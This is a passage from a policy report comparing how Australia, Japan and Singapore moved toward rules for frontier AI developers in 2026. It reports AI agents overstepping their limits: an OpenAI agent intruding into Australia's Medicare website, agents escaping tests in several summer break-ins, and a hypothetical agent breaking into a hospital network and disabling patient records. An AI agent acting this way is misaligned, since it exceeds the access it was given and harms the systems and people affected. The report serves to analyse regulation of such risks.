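The frontier duties involve no such exchange. Developers don't currently need Australian approval to release a model, so there is no approval to speed up, and the duties can only add to their work. The duties might still help developers indirectly by making Australians more willing to accept AI. OpenAI is involved in building a large data centre outside Sydney, and AI companies face a growing backlash in Australia, so public acceptance has some commercial value to them. The government has published no estimate of this effect.

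In the July speech, Albanese still warned that trying to legislate for every possible risk would create "the risk of Australia missing out on investment altogether". He also promised to consult Australia's trading partners on the standards, which probably means the United States above all.

### When the bill is due

Reports about the timetable differ mainly because some give the expected year and others address whether a date has been set. In July Albanese said the government would aim to bring legislation for the AI standards to parliament in early 2027. On 10 November Reuters reported that the bill with the new protections would come in 2027, while EconoTimes reported that the government had set no date. On 1 December Information Age still expected AI safety legislation in 2027.

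The government has a target year for introducing the bill but has not announced a date. Introduction early in that year is less certain for the frontier duties than for data centres, because Albanese gave that target before he announced the frontier duties, and officials still have to settle a threshold, penalties, a reporting deadline and the regulator's powers. Parliament must then pass the bill, and companies will probably get some time to prepare. Until the duties take effect, developers will largely decide for themselves what to tell Australia about incidents like the one in June.

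## Japan drafts penalties for its AI law, 2026

In June 2026 the Japanese government still planned to deal with dangerous AI mainly by cooperating with the companies that make it. On 27 November, 17 days after Australia announced its six duties, a government panel outlined a bill that would let officials give those companies orders and punish them for disobeying. The bill would cover very few companies, and ministers were also removing rules that slow AI use.

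### The June revision of the Basic Plan

The government adopted its first AI Basic Plan under the AI Promotion Act in December 2025. Officials released the first draft revision only about six months later because the technology had advanced quickly. According to Japan Herald's *Japan to enhance global cooperation on AI risks*, they were concerned about cyberattacks that exploit AI models such as Anthropic's Claude Mythos. Mythos is unusually good at finding and exploiting security flaws. The government's response was to cooperate more closely with AI developers and foreign agencies.

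The Japan Association of New Economy, a business group, complained to the Cabinet Office that companies had less than a week to comment on the draft. It asked for about a month.

The cabinet adopted the revised plan on 14 July. The Cabinet Office's July draft had kept the first plan's four policies, so AI governance remained one of them, alongside faster AI use, stronger domestic development and changes to society. But One Asia Lawyers' *日本のAI法制* (2026) notes that the final plan also promises "proactive and constant" review of the rules, including the AI law itself.

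The ruling Liberal Democratic Party (LDP) was already moving towards binding rules. Its AI panel had raised the idea of penalties in April. In May the party published *AIホワイトペーパー2.0* (2026), a white paper that proposes to replace the debate over strong or weak regulation with "designing trust". MLex's *Japan's ruling party proposes stronger AI oversight while promoting innovation* (2026) describes the party's approach as combining soft and hard law.

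### Why cooperation was no longer enough

The most direct evidence came from the government's own inquiries. Article 16 of the act lets officials investigate, but it doesn't oblige anyone to answer. According to 日本時事新聞, the working group that drafted the amendment wrote that some businesses had not cooperated with a survey under this article. It did not name them or describe the survey, so it is unclear whether they included frontier developers.

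Even if every company had answered, Article 16 would still have had gaps. At the working group's first meeting, on 28 October, one member doubted that officials could use the article to ask for a report before anyone's rights had been infringed. Another said that sector laws regulate the use of AI, leaving the development and testing of models without any rules. A third thought it might be time for the law to require some disclosure.

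The danger from AI had also grown. In 2019, AI agents could complete tasks that take a human expert about a second, on their own and with an 80% success rate. By 2026, they could do the same with tasks that take an expert about three hours, according to a paper for a new government council on AI and digital reform, which first met on 22 October, 日本時事新聞 reported. The paper also raised the possibility of rapid "recursive self-improvement", in which AI keeps making itself better.

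The summer's break-ins by AI agents, including the one at Australia's Medicare website, probably also influenced the Japanese government. The working group cited unexpected behaviour by AI as one reason to legislate, and officials later gave intrusion into other companies' servers as an example of what developers must prevent.

Kyodo News reported on 11 November that Japan's government wanted to be able to act against malicious companies that refused to discuss a problem. The Chinese technology site IT之家 relayed the report in *日本政府考虑对前沿AI失控行为设立处罚措施* (2026).

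### Three drafts in three weeks

The working group's membership made a proposal for some kind of legal duty likely from the start. Three of its seven members, Tonomura, Okada and Ikegai, had helped write the binding draft of February 2024. Its chair, the law professor Shishido, had told the reform council six days before the group's first meeting that the government needed a legal basis for obtaining reports from AI developers. The other members included an official from Keidanren, the business federation, and the chief executive of the AI company ABEJA.

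The table shows how the proposal developed. The first column comes from 日本時事新聞's account of the working group's papers for its 11 November meeting, and the second from the newspaper's account of the outline that members circulated a week later. The third combines Jiji Press's *Japan to Revise AI Law to Introduce Penalties* with Faisal's *Japan Gives Its AI Law Teeth* (2026). The inspections, the penalty for false reports and the maximum penalties come only from Faisal, who writes for a small technology site, so they are less certain than the rest.

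| | 11 November | 18 November | 27 November |
|---|---|---|---|
| Duty to take safety measures | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Reports to the government | To collect information about risks | After serious harm, and when the government asks | After serious incidents |
| Government powers | Recommendations and orders | Recommendations and orders | Recommendations, orders and on-site inspections |
| Grounds for a penalty | Defying an order | Defying an order or failing to report | Defying an order or making a false report |
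| Maximum penalty | Not stated | Not stated | ¥100 million fine, one year in prison |
| Foreign developers | Left for discussion | Covered if people in Japan use the service enough | Covered |

### Which developers the law would cover

On 11 November the working group's officials divided AI into two levels of performance and risks into two kinds. They thought a new law was needed only where AI above a certain level of performance posed one of a few specified risks. Existing laws and guidelines would deal with the other three combinations.

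The specified risks are that AI is misused for cyberattacks or for chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or explosive terrorism, or that it behaves unexpectedly and seriously disrupts society. California's law lists similar risks. In early 2025 the Japanese government's advisers thought new rules on these risks could wait.

The law would apply to a company only if its AI is capable enough to play a central part in causing serious harm and people in Japan use it to some extent. According to Faisal, the government would formally designate the companies that meet both conditions, and OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and China's DeepSeek would qualify if their services were used widely enough. Companies would therefore know whether they are covered, which Australian companies are unsure of.

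The government hasn't said how it will measure performance. The working group looked at the EU's and California's computing thresholds. One member argued that Japan should also measure what models can do, because the computing power needed for a given ability will keep falling. That is sensible, though companies would find it harder to test their own models' capabilities than to check them against a computing threshold.

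The working group was inclined to leave out specialised AI with little potential for harm. It was also cautious about putting the same duties on companies that build products on someone else's model, since the model's supplier is better placed to make it safe. Ordinary users of AI would not face penalties under the amendment.

The amendment would apply to companies that provide AI as a service, so it is unclear whether it would cover open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, or models that a developer uses only internally. The developer of an open-weight model may not provide a service at all, and members noted that nobody may know who the developer is. The agent that entered the Medicare website is an example of an internally used model. OpenAI would probably be a designated company because of ChatGPT, but its duty to take safety measures might not cover an agent that it never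 offers to customers. The officials' November papers left open how to regulate research and development before a service exists.

### The safety measures

According to Kyodo's later report, which IT之家 relayed in *日本拟修改人工智能法* (2026), companies would have to ensure, for example, that their AI refuses to explain how to carry out a cyberattack or make a biological weapon, and that it does not unexpectedly break into other companies' servers. Faisal adds that providers of AI with offensive hacking abilities would have to verify who their users are.

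Refusals are the easiest of these to check, because an official can test them by questioning the model. But a model may refuse a direct question and answer a disguised one, and refusals don't stop an agent that exceeds its limits while doing a harmless job. The reform council's paper offers a broader approach, in which developers would secure the whole system around an agent, including by limiting its permissions, identifying who is running it and logging what it does. The amendment might include some of these measures in its detailed rules.

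Japan's AI Safety Institute would assess models' abilities and judge whether the safeguards were adequate. This would be a big change for the institute, which has had no formal role in enforcement. It would also give the government its own assessment of a model, although a useful one may require more access than an ordinary customer has.

### No requirement to publish a safety framework

The working group's list of 18 November has five items: the safety duty, reports, recommendations and orders, penalties, and a larger role for the institute. It does not include a requirement to write or publish safety frameworks, and none of the reports on the later outline mentions one.

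Japan's draft is stricter than California's law in one respect. California requires developers to follow the measures they choose, but Japanese officials could order better measures if they judged a developer's own to be inadequate, even if the developer had followed them.

The public would learn much less, however. A researcher can read a framework published under Californian law and notice that a developer has skipped a promised test, but people outside the Japanese government might never see what a developer reports to it. Japan loses little for now because most of the companies concerned have to publish frameworks in California anyway, though it is less clear whether DeepSeek does.

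### What happens to a developer that ignores a request

Consider again the AI agent that breaks into a Japanese hospital's network and disables the patient records, after its foreign developer saw similar behaviour in its own tests. Under the 2025 act, officials could ask for the test results but not insist on them. Under the proposed amendment, the case would probably go like this:

1. Before the incident, the government has designated the developer because its model is powerful and many people in Japan use it.
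2. The developer must report the incident because patients have suffered serious harm. The government has not announced a deadline. The developer stays silent.
3. Officials hear about the attack from the hospital and demand a report, including the earlier test results. In the draft of 18 November, ignoring this demand is already grounds for a penalty.
4. The AI Safety Institute assesses the model, and officials may inspect the developer's offices.
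5. If they find the safeguards inadequate, the government recommends a remedy, such as blocking the agent from hospital systems. If the developer ignores the recommendation, the government can publish its name.
6. The government orders the developer to carry out the remedy.
7. If the developer disobeys, it faces a fine of up to ¥100 million (about $628,000), and individuals face up to a year in prison.

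The working group called this an "indirect" penalty because the law would punish a company for defying the government, not for the unsafe model itself. The developer in this example could obey at the sixth step and pay no penalty for what happened at the hospital, although patients could still sue. That is lenient towards a company that has hidden alarming test results, but it makes the law easier to accept for companies that fear prosecution over an honest mistake and may make them more willing to report one.

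The indirect penalty can still work before anyone is hurt. If the institute found that a model helped with biological weapons, officials could recommend and then order a fix. The group wanted the government to be able to collect information when serious harm was likely, as well as after it had occurred. But a developer's duty to report seems to begin only after serious harm has occurred, so a near miss might go unreported unless officials already knew enough to ask.

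Inspections would be the weakest step against a foreign company. Japanese officials can enter an office in Tokyo, but they would need American help to inspect a laboratory in San Francisco. They could at least contact OpenAI and Anthropic through their Japanese subsidiaries, which took part in the working group's hearing. For companies without an office in Japan, the government could copy South Korea's rule on local representatives.

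### Five minutes of revenue

Anthropic had revenue of $17 billion in the third quarter of 2026, according to *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter...* (Fortune, November 2026). At that rate, its revenue equals Japan's maximum fine about every five minutes. Japan's maximum is about 30 times South Korea's and somewhat below California's $1 million per violation. The EU's maximum, 3% of worldwide turnover, would be about $2 billion for a company with the same annualized revenue.

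A fine this small would not persuade a frontier developer to delay a profitable model. The prison term may have more effect, at least on managers who live in Japan. An executive in California is very unlikely to go to a Japanese prison for disobeying an order, but the head of a Japanese subsidiary would have a strong personal reason to get headquarters to answer the letter. Whether the subsidiary's head could be liable for a decision made abroad depends on how the bill defines the offence.

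Most of the pressure to comply would probably come from public exposure. The 2025 act has no article on naming companies, and the amendment would add one. Japanese banks and manufacturers would find it awkward to keep using a model whose developer was publicly defying a safety order, and ministries would find it harder still. The threat is strongest against companies that sell to large Japanese customers, as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google do, and weak against a developer whose users mostly download a free model. Neither Jiji nor Faisal mentions a power to block a service.

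The penalties might also lead developers to give Japan higher priority when several governments contact them in a crisis, which was a goal of the 2024 proposal. Even a small criminal penalty could be enough, because a company's lawyers rarely advise it to ignore a legal demand.

### What companies and experts said

The working group invited NTT, Sakana AI, SB Intuitions, Anthropic, Google and OpenAI to its meeting of 11 November. The Cabinet Office has not published the papers from Sakana AI or OpenAI.

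Google warned against a rigid approach and asked the government not to impose duties that apply before a model's release. It wanted incident reports limited to cases that had caused serious damage in Japan. Under that limit, an intrusion like the one at the Medicare website would not have required a report even if the website had been Japanese, because it seems to have caused no serious damage.

Anthropic took nearly the opposite position, telling the working group that voluntary efforts by developers were "insufficient". It supported clear rules and government oversight for the most advanced developers, including legally required incident reports and a risk report every six months. It also wanted countries to accept one another's evaluations and reports so it would not have to repeat the work. Anthropic already has to meet similar requirements in California, so complying with a Japanese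 law would cost it less than it would cost a new competitor, but its point about duplicated work is fair.

SB Intuitions, SoftBank's AI subsidiary, asked officials to limit their demands and protect trade secrets. Its main worry, which some members of the working group shared, was that a law would burden only Japanese companies if it failed to reach foreign ones. This is a stronger objection than the usual one, that regulation hinders innovation, because Japan can easily enforce an order against SoftBank but may struggle to enforce one against DeepSeek.

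By 18 November the working group's list of provisions included protection for trade secrets, consistency with foreign laws, less duplication and coverage of foreign services, but not Anthropic's half-yearly risk reports.

One member objected that the AI law should not cover every risk that privacy or sector laws could handle. Others feared that companies unsure whether the law covered them would become too cautious, an argument the government's advisers had also made in 2025. Some comments instead favoured emergency orders and direct punishment where public safety was at stake, which went further than the proposed indirect penalties.

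### The timetable for the Diet

The government wants to finish the bill early and submit it to the Diet, Japan's parliament. Faisal expects it to do so in the 2027 ordinary session, which usually opens in mid-January. The original act passed parliament in three months with little opposition. This bill may take longer because it creates criminal penalties, and officials must still decide the performance threshold, the number of users and the reporting deadline.

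The drafting has gone faster than ministers first suggested. When the reform council met on 22 October, Chief Cabinet Secretary Minoru Kihara asked for a review of the AI law but set no deadline, and he put off stronger AI governance until after the New Year. Five weeks later, the panel had an outline of the bill.

### Removing other rules at the same time

On 22 October, the council spent more of its agenda on making AI easier to use than on the AI law's weaknesses. To speed up adoption, Kihara wanted three things by the end of the year: a picture of what AI should have changed by 2030, principles for reforming regulation, and a plan for faster use. The proposed principles included removing rules that unreasonably require a person or a paper document, and using advanced technology by default where it clearly does better than people.

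Some changes were already under way. The health ministry was considering letting one doctor, instead of two, read the images from public health screening. Police had eased the conditions for testing robots that travel on pavements. In July, parliament relaxed limits on using personal data to develop AI and strengthened safeguards against misuse, according to Tuoi Tre News' *Japan eases privacy rules to boost AI development* (2026).

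A separate panel first met on 24 November, three days before the outline of the bill. It was to consider how far AI may do work reserved for licensed professionals and who is responsible when an AI agent makes a contract, such as an order that exceeds its user's budget. 日本時事新聞 reported that the panel planned to settle its basic approach by the end of the year. The government's regulatory reform council also began discussing barriers to AI and self-driving vehicles, and aims to make recommendations around May 2027, according to News On Japan's *Japan Discusses Regulatory Reforms to Promote AI*.

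Low adoption was still the reason for this work. Only 8.9% of health care and welfare organisations and 12.4% of transport organisations had adopted generative AI, according to 日本時事新聞's *政府のAI戦略専門調査会、2030年の「AX」像の試案を提示* (2026).

Officials saw no contradiction in loosening some rules while tightening others. Akihisa Shiozaki, a state minister at the Cabinet Office, told the working group that a simple debate about strengthening or loosening regulation was no longer adequate. Seven members of the regulatory reform council had argued similarly in June in *成長戦略の実現に向けたAI時代の規制・制度改革に関する意見* (Ochiai, Nakamuro, Ashizawa and colleagues, 2026). They wanted to modernise rules according to risk, which could mean creating or tightening some of them. A government can sensibly stop requiring a second doctor to check an X-ray and still require a safety test for a model that can attack a power grid, because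 the two checks have almost nothing in common.

### A narrow exception to the promotion act

The working group wrote that Japan did not need to change its basic policy of promoting AI, and that regulating AI development or use as such would not be appropriate. In keeping with this, the amendment would bind perhaps a handful of companies, most of them foreign, and leave the promotion act's plans, budgets and guidelines in place. A Japanese manufacturer or hospital that uses AI would have no new duties.

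The new proposal is still a large exception, in principle, to Japan's voluntary approach. In 2025 the government treated guidance without penalties as sufficient for every company, including the most powerful developers. It now accepts the 2024 draft's central argument that a few developers are different and the state needs legal power over them. The new proposal is lighter than that draft, which would have required regular reports and internal systems for seven specific tasks.

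The amendment also fits the test that the government's advisers set in 2025, which was to legislate only where voluntary efforts would not work. The advisers applied the test to how they expected companies to behave in general, while the working group applied it to companies that had refused to answer. If SoftBank's government-backed project produces a sufficiently powerful model, the duties that now seem aimed at OpenAI and Anthropic would also apply to a Japanese developer, without any further change in policy.

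## Singapore reconsiders voluntary safeguards, 2026

Singapore spent most of 2026 adding to its voluntary guidance. By October its ministers were studying stronger safeguards for high-risk AI, but unlike Australia and Japan, Singapore had not proposed any duties on frontier developers by early December. The ministers' most ambitious ideas were for rules that many countries would share.

### Guidance for organisations that deploy agents

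In January 2026 IMDA, the government agency behind AI Verify, published a voluntary framework for AI agents, which can buy, send or delete things without a person approving each step. Conventus Law sorts the framework's advice into organisational governance, technical safeguards, human oversight and help for end users.

IMDA recommends giving an AI agent only the access it needs, logging its actions and keeping a way to undo them, according to *AI Regulation In Singapore And Hong Kong* (Haylock, 2026). A clinic using an agent to manage appointments, for example, would let it read the calendar but not the medical records. The clinic would also decide who is accountable for the agent and whom staff should alert if something goes wrong.

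The clinic should tell patients that they are dealing with an AI agent. A member of staff should approve anything high-stakes or irreversible, such as deleting a patient's file, as the digital ministry told parliament in May (MDDI, 2026). A clinic that ignored this guidance would face no penalty under the framework, though privacy law would still apply.

This is good advice for a clinic, but it covers little of what a safety framework does. A developer could follow it closely without testing whether its model helps people make biological weapons.

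IMDA added case studies in May, then a starter kit for testing agents in October. *Singapore launches new toolkit to help firms test AI agents* (Chee, 2026) reports that testers check both whether an agent's result was right and how the agent reached it, including which tools and information it used and whether it respected its permissions. IMDA also announced the first five accredited testing companies, including PwC Singapore. Accreditation makes it easier to find a competent outside tester, but companies do not have to hire one.

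### What would make the guidance binding

Members of parliament kept asking when the government would turn guidance into rules. In May, Sylvia Lim asked what would trigger such rules for AI agents in high-risk sectors. MDDI did not name a trigger, replying that uses and safeguards were still evolving.

Alex Yeo got a fuller answer on 7 July. He quoted the government's promise in its updated AI strategy to "regulate or legislate where necessary and effective", and asked what the thresholds were. MDDI said the need for regulation depends on how people deploy the technology, what harm it may cause and whether existing measures work. If those measures don't work, MDDI said, the government will act once it can design a suitable response. When another member asked in August about mandatory requirements for high-consequence uses, MDDI referred him to the July answer.

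These criteria are reasonable but loose enough to justify almost any decision. They seem to favour a duty for frontier developers, because the possible harm is very large and Singapore's existing laws mostly cover how people use AI, not how developers test it. It is harder to say whether Singapore can design a response that a foreign developer would obey.

MDDI also said that guidelines "may not be for compliance at the outset" but give regulators useful feedback for later policy. The voluntary frameworks could therefore become the basis for binding rules, at least for companies that deploy AI.

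### What the Microsoft partnership provides

In April Singapore's cybersecurity agency warned that frontier models could reportedly cut the time needed to find and exploit software flaws from months to hours, which gave the government a specific reason to want access to them. According to MDDI, the MP Chua Kheng Wee Louis asked in May whether the government had access to Anthropic's Mythos and could assess its hacking ability.

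On 12 June IMDA signed a memorandum of understanding with Microsoft. According to The Straits Times' *Singapore, Microsoft to explore ways to test the safety of frontier AI* (2026), they agreed to explore ways of getting access to frontier models for safety and security tests, to develop test methods together, and to exchange information.

| What the government may want | Under the memorandum | What a statute could add |
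|---|---|---|
| To test a model | The two sides explore access | A right to test, with a deadline for giving access |
| Tests that work in several languages | Joint work on methods | Little, since this mainly takes expertise |
| Information about risks | Exchange by agreement | Compulsory reports, including unflattering ones |
| A fix for a dangerous model | A request | An order, with a penalty for ignoring it |

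The partnership could give Singapore's officials a chance to test a model themselves, which California's law does not give that state's officials. A country could have either a framework mandate or government testing without the other.

The memorandum's main weakness is that it depends on Microsoft's goodwill. A tester who needs the company's permission to examine its next model has a reason to soften any criticism of the current one. Microsoft also can't promise access to models it doesn't control. It sells other developers' models as well as its own, but a developer such as OpenAI would presumably decide who may examine its models before release.

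The US government can also restrict access, and it issued an export order against Anthropic's leading models on the day IMDA signed the memorandum. MDDI told parliament in July that frontier models met only a small proportion of demand, and that Singapore should be "realistic" and use several providers. A Singaporean statute could not have overridden the US order.

### From aviation to "insufficient" safeguards

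On 17 September, five days after Anthropic's chief executive called for AI companies to slow down, digital minister Josephine Teo wrote that AI may eventually need a safety regime like civil aviation's. She described the thousands of standards and regulations that keep passengers safe, and added that "in time to come, we will need similar set-ups for AI" (Lee, 2026, *AI may need aviation-style safety regulations to gain trust*).

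Aviation is a more demanding model than the early cars in Teo's 2024 speech, because governments approve aircraft designs before the aircraft carry passengers. But Teo set no date, and the immediate work she described (developing tests, building expertise and giving practical guidance) was already under way.

A week later, her colleague Tan Kiat How said in more detail what he wanted countries to agree on: how to evaluate models, and when extra safeguards should apply, such as after a model crosses a capability threshold. His examples of safeguards included limiting a model's tools and testing attempts to get round its protections (Lee, 2026, *Countries can find common ground on AI safeguards, incident reporting*). Much of this would fit in a developer's safety framework, but Tan proposed it as common ground between countries, not as a duty in Singaporean law.

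On 2 October Teo called AI companies' existing safeguards insufficient. According to CNA's *Existing safeguards by AI companies insufficient as models grow more capable* (2026), she said malicious users can get round content filters, user verification and pre-release testing by switching to openly available models. That reason does little to support a mandate, because a law that made OpenAI test more carefully would not stop someone who had downloaded another company's model. Teo's answer was several layers of protection, including AI that defends computer systems (Chee, *Use AI to fight AI threats as part of Singapore’s multi-layered approach*, 2026).

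Her argument holds for deliberate misuse, but less well for cases where a developer's own agent escapes from a test, as happened in several of the summer's break-ins. Only the developer can prevent such escapes, and a law could require it to try.

### What ministers told parliament in October

On 6 October Teo told parliament in writing that Singapore was still studying stronger safeguards for high-risk AI use. She added that no government agency had received a report of a cyberattack by an unsupervised AI agent. The next day Tan said the government was reviewing how to adapt and strengthen its frameworks as agents become more autonomous (Tan, 2026, *Existing guidelines apply to agentic AI risks; government reviewing safeguards*).

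The change was smaller than some headlines suggested, because MDDI had given parliament nearly the same answer about reviewing frameworks a year earlier. The phrase "stronger safeguards" was a firmer signal, but ministers did not promise a bill, and a study can lead to tighter guidance, new rules for banks or hospitals, a statute or nothing. Safeguards for high-risk uses might also not cover frontier developers at all.

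The MP Alex Yam asked whether developers must promptly tell the authorities about incidents. In the reply reported in AsiaOne's *Cannot wait for others to tell us* (2026), Tan did not identify any such duty. He said Singapore "certainly welcomes" frontier companies taking responsibility, but could not just wait for others to say they were hacking it. He argued that organisations had to protect themselves, and said the government would keep its existing reporting rules under review.

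Tan was right that criminals don't report their own attacks, but a frontier developer may know about a break-in before the victim does. OpenAI did in the Medicare case, and good defences would not have made the company tell Australia sooner.

On 13 October K Shanmugam, the coordinating minister for national security, said Singapore and several other countries had asked frontier companies for full transparency and quicker sharing of information. The companies had generally shown "an attitude of cooperation", according to CNA's *Singapore asks major tech firms for full transparency, quicker information-sharing* (2026). Cooperation may be enough for a while, but Japan also relied on it until some businesses failed to cooperate with a government survey.

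### Wong's incident-reporting pilot

At an online meeting of 22 countries and the European Commission on 28 October, Prime Minister Lawrence Wong proposed an international incident-reporting pilot. Interested countries would first agree on common incident categories and what information to share, then explore how to collect and exchange it securely. They would consider a wider framework only after seeing what worked.

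Wong did not specify who would report incidents. He pointed out that knowledge about the safety of frontier models comes from their developers, but that businesses and governments also encounter failures when they use the models, according to AsiaOne's *PM Wong proposes international AI incident-reporting pilot to strengthen frontier AI safety* (2026). Reports could therefore come from a bank or a ministry as well as a developer. Each report would probably go to the reporting organisation's own government, which would share it with the other governments. Wong did not propose a central authority or a legal duty to report.

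He also wanted countries to learn from near misses that trigger no existing reporting requirement. For example, an AI agent at a Singaporean bank might try to pay a customer's savings into the wrong account, and an employee might stop it before anyone loses money. Under the pilot, the bank could tell a Singaporean regulator, which could alert Finnish officials, who could warn banks that use the same model.

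The pilot would be useful and take fairly little effort, but it would help less with incidents that only the developer knows about. In the Medicare case, Australia could have shared what it knew with Singapore from September, but the pilot would not have required OpenAI to tell Australia in August.

### Why a small state might prefer an international rule

A developer could fairly easily leave Singapore to avoid a rule, but it could hardly leave every country that shared the rule, especially if the EU were among them. Shared rules would also spread the cost of testing and keep Singapore from standing out as a target for American complaints.

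That last advantage became more important in November. *S'pore studying US chip export restrictions, seeking 'trusted access' for legitimate businesses* (Ng, 2026) reports that a new US rule will require companies in Singapore and other countries to apply for licences to import AI chips. A government that is asking Washington for chips has a reason not to start a dispute with it over American AI developers, though ministers have not given this as a reason for avoiding a mandate.

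International rules also suit Singapore's economic plans. Wong said in May that small, open economies like Singapore and New Zealand were unlikely to build the largest models but could lead in using them, according to The Star's *New Zealand and Singapore can collaborate more on AI* (2026). Tan compared this ambition with Singapore's success as a financial centre, where foreign companies and investors operate with confidence. That comparison supports binding rules, perhaps more than he intended, because Singapore's financial regulator licenses and fines banks.

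Foreign Minister Vivian Balakrishnan had gone further than Wong on 26 September, when he proposed a UN framework convention on AI safety at the United Nations (Garekar, 2026, *Singapore proposes a UN framework convention on AI safety*). He wanted common rules, testing standards and perhaps a new international institution, according to CNA's *Singapore proposes UN framework for global AI safeguards* (2026).

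A framework convention usually sets general aims and leaves detailed duties to later agreements. Countries adopted the UN climate convention in 1992 and took another five years to agree on binding emissions targets. Frontier AI may change radically in five years. Treaties also bind governments rather than companies, so Singapore would probably still need a domestic law to impose duties on OpenAI or Google.

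Singapore could pursue both a treaty and a modest national rule. The rule could, for example, require frontier developers to tell the government when one of their models enters a Singaporean computer system without permission. A company seems very unlikely to leave even a small market over that requirement.

### What the aviation comparison implies

Wong used aviation as a model because the industry studies accidents and near misses to prevent future accidents. But aviation reporting rests on binding law. Under the 1944 Chicago Convention and its annexes, countries investigate accidents and serious incidents, and run mandatory reporting systems alongside voluntary ones. National laws then require airlines, pilots and others to report.

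The voluntary systems are the better precedent for Wong's pilot programme. In the United States, pilots can report their own mistakes confidentially to NASA, and in return the aviation regulator usually waives penalties for unintentional violations. This encourages pilots to report only because the regulator could otherwise penalise them. Singapore can't offer frontier developers the same bargain while it places no duties on them that they could be penalised for breaking.

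Teo's aviation comparison also leaves out people affected by AI agents they did not choose to use. She argued that safety helps an industry grow because neither passengers nor crew would board a plane without safety assurances. Customers can likewise refuse to use a company's agents if they make mistakes, which puts pressure on the company. But Australia's health officials were not customers of the OpenAI agent that entered their website, and they had no chance to refuse it.

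Ministers can fairly reply that aviation built its rules over decades and that AI testing is still immature. In February, asked about making content filters and watermarks compulsory for high-risk AI tools, MDDI said testing standards and technical solutions were still developing. That is a good reason not to copy aircraft certification yet, but a weak one for delaying incident reporting, which doesn't require mature tests and would give regulators some of the experience they say they need.

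### The position in December 2026

The government was still choosing standards and study over legislation in November. On 4 November the MP Tin Pei Ling proposed a national registry where people could check an AI agent's identity and what it is allowed to do. According to AsiaOne's *Who answers for AI agents?* (2026), Jasmin Lau, a senior minister of state, supported the aim but said the government would first work with industry and build on emerging standards, then assess whether a registry might eventually be needed.

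Singapore is already developing some safeguards for AI agents. The Monetary Authority of Singapore is working with banks and AI companies on a system to check an agent's authority before a transaction goes through. IMDA is exploring with Google, Cloudflare and others whether the internet's domain name system could be used to identify agents. The government's technology agency is building a register of its own agents and the officers responsible for them. These projects would help establish who is responsible for an agent in use, but they don't cover how developers test the underlying models.

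Singapore will chair the Association of Southeast Asian Nations (ASEAN) in 2027 and plans to promote common testing tools and international standards for AI agents there. By early December 2026, the government had not announced a bill on frontier AI or a date for finishing its study of stronger safeguards.
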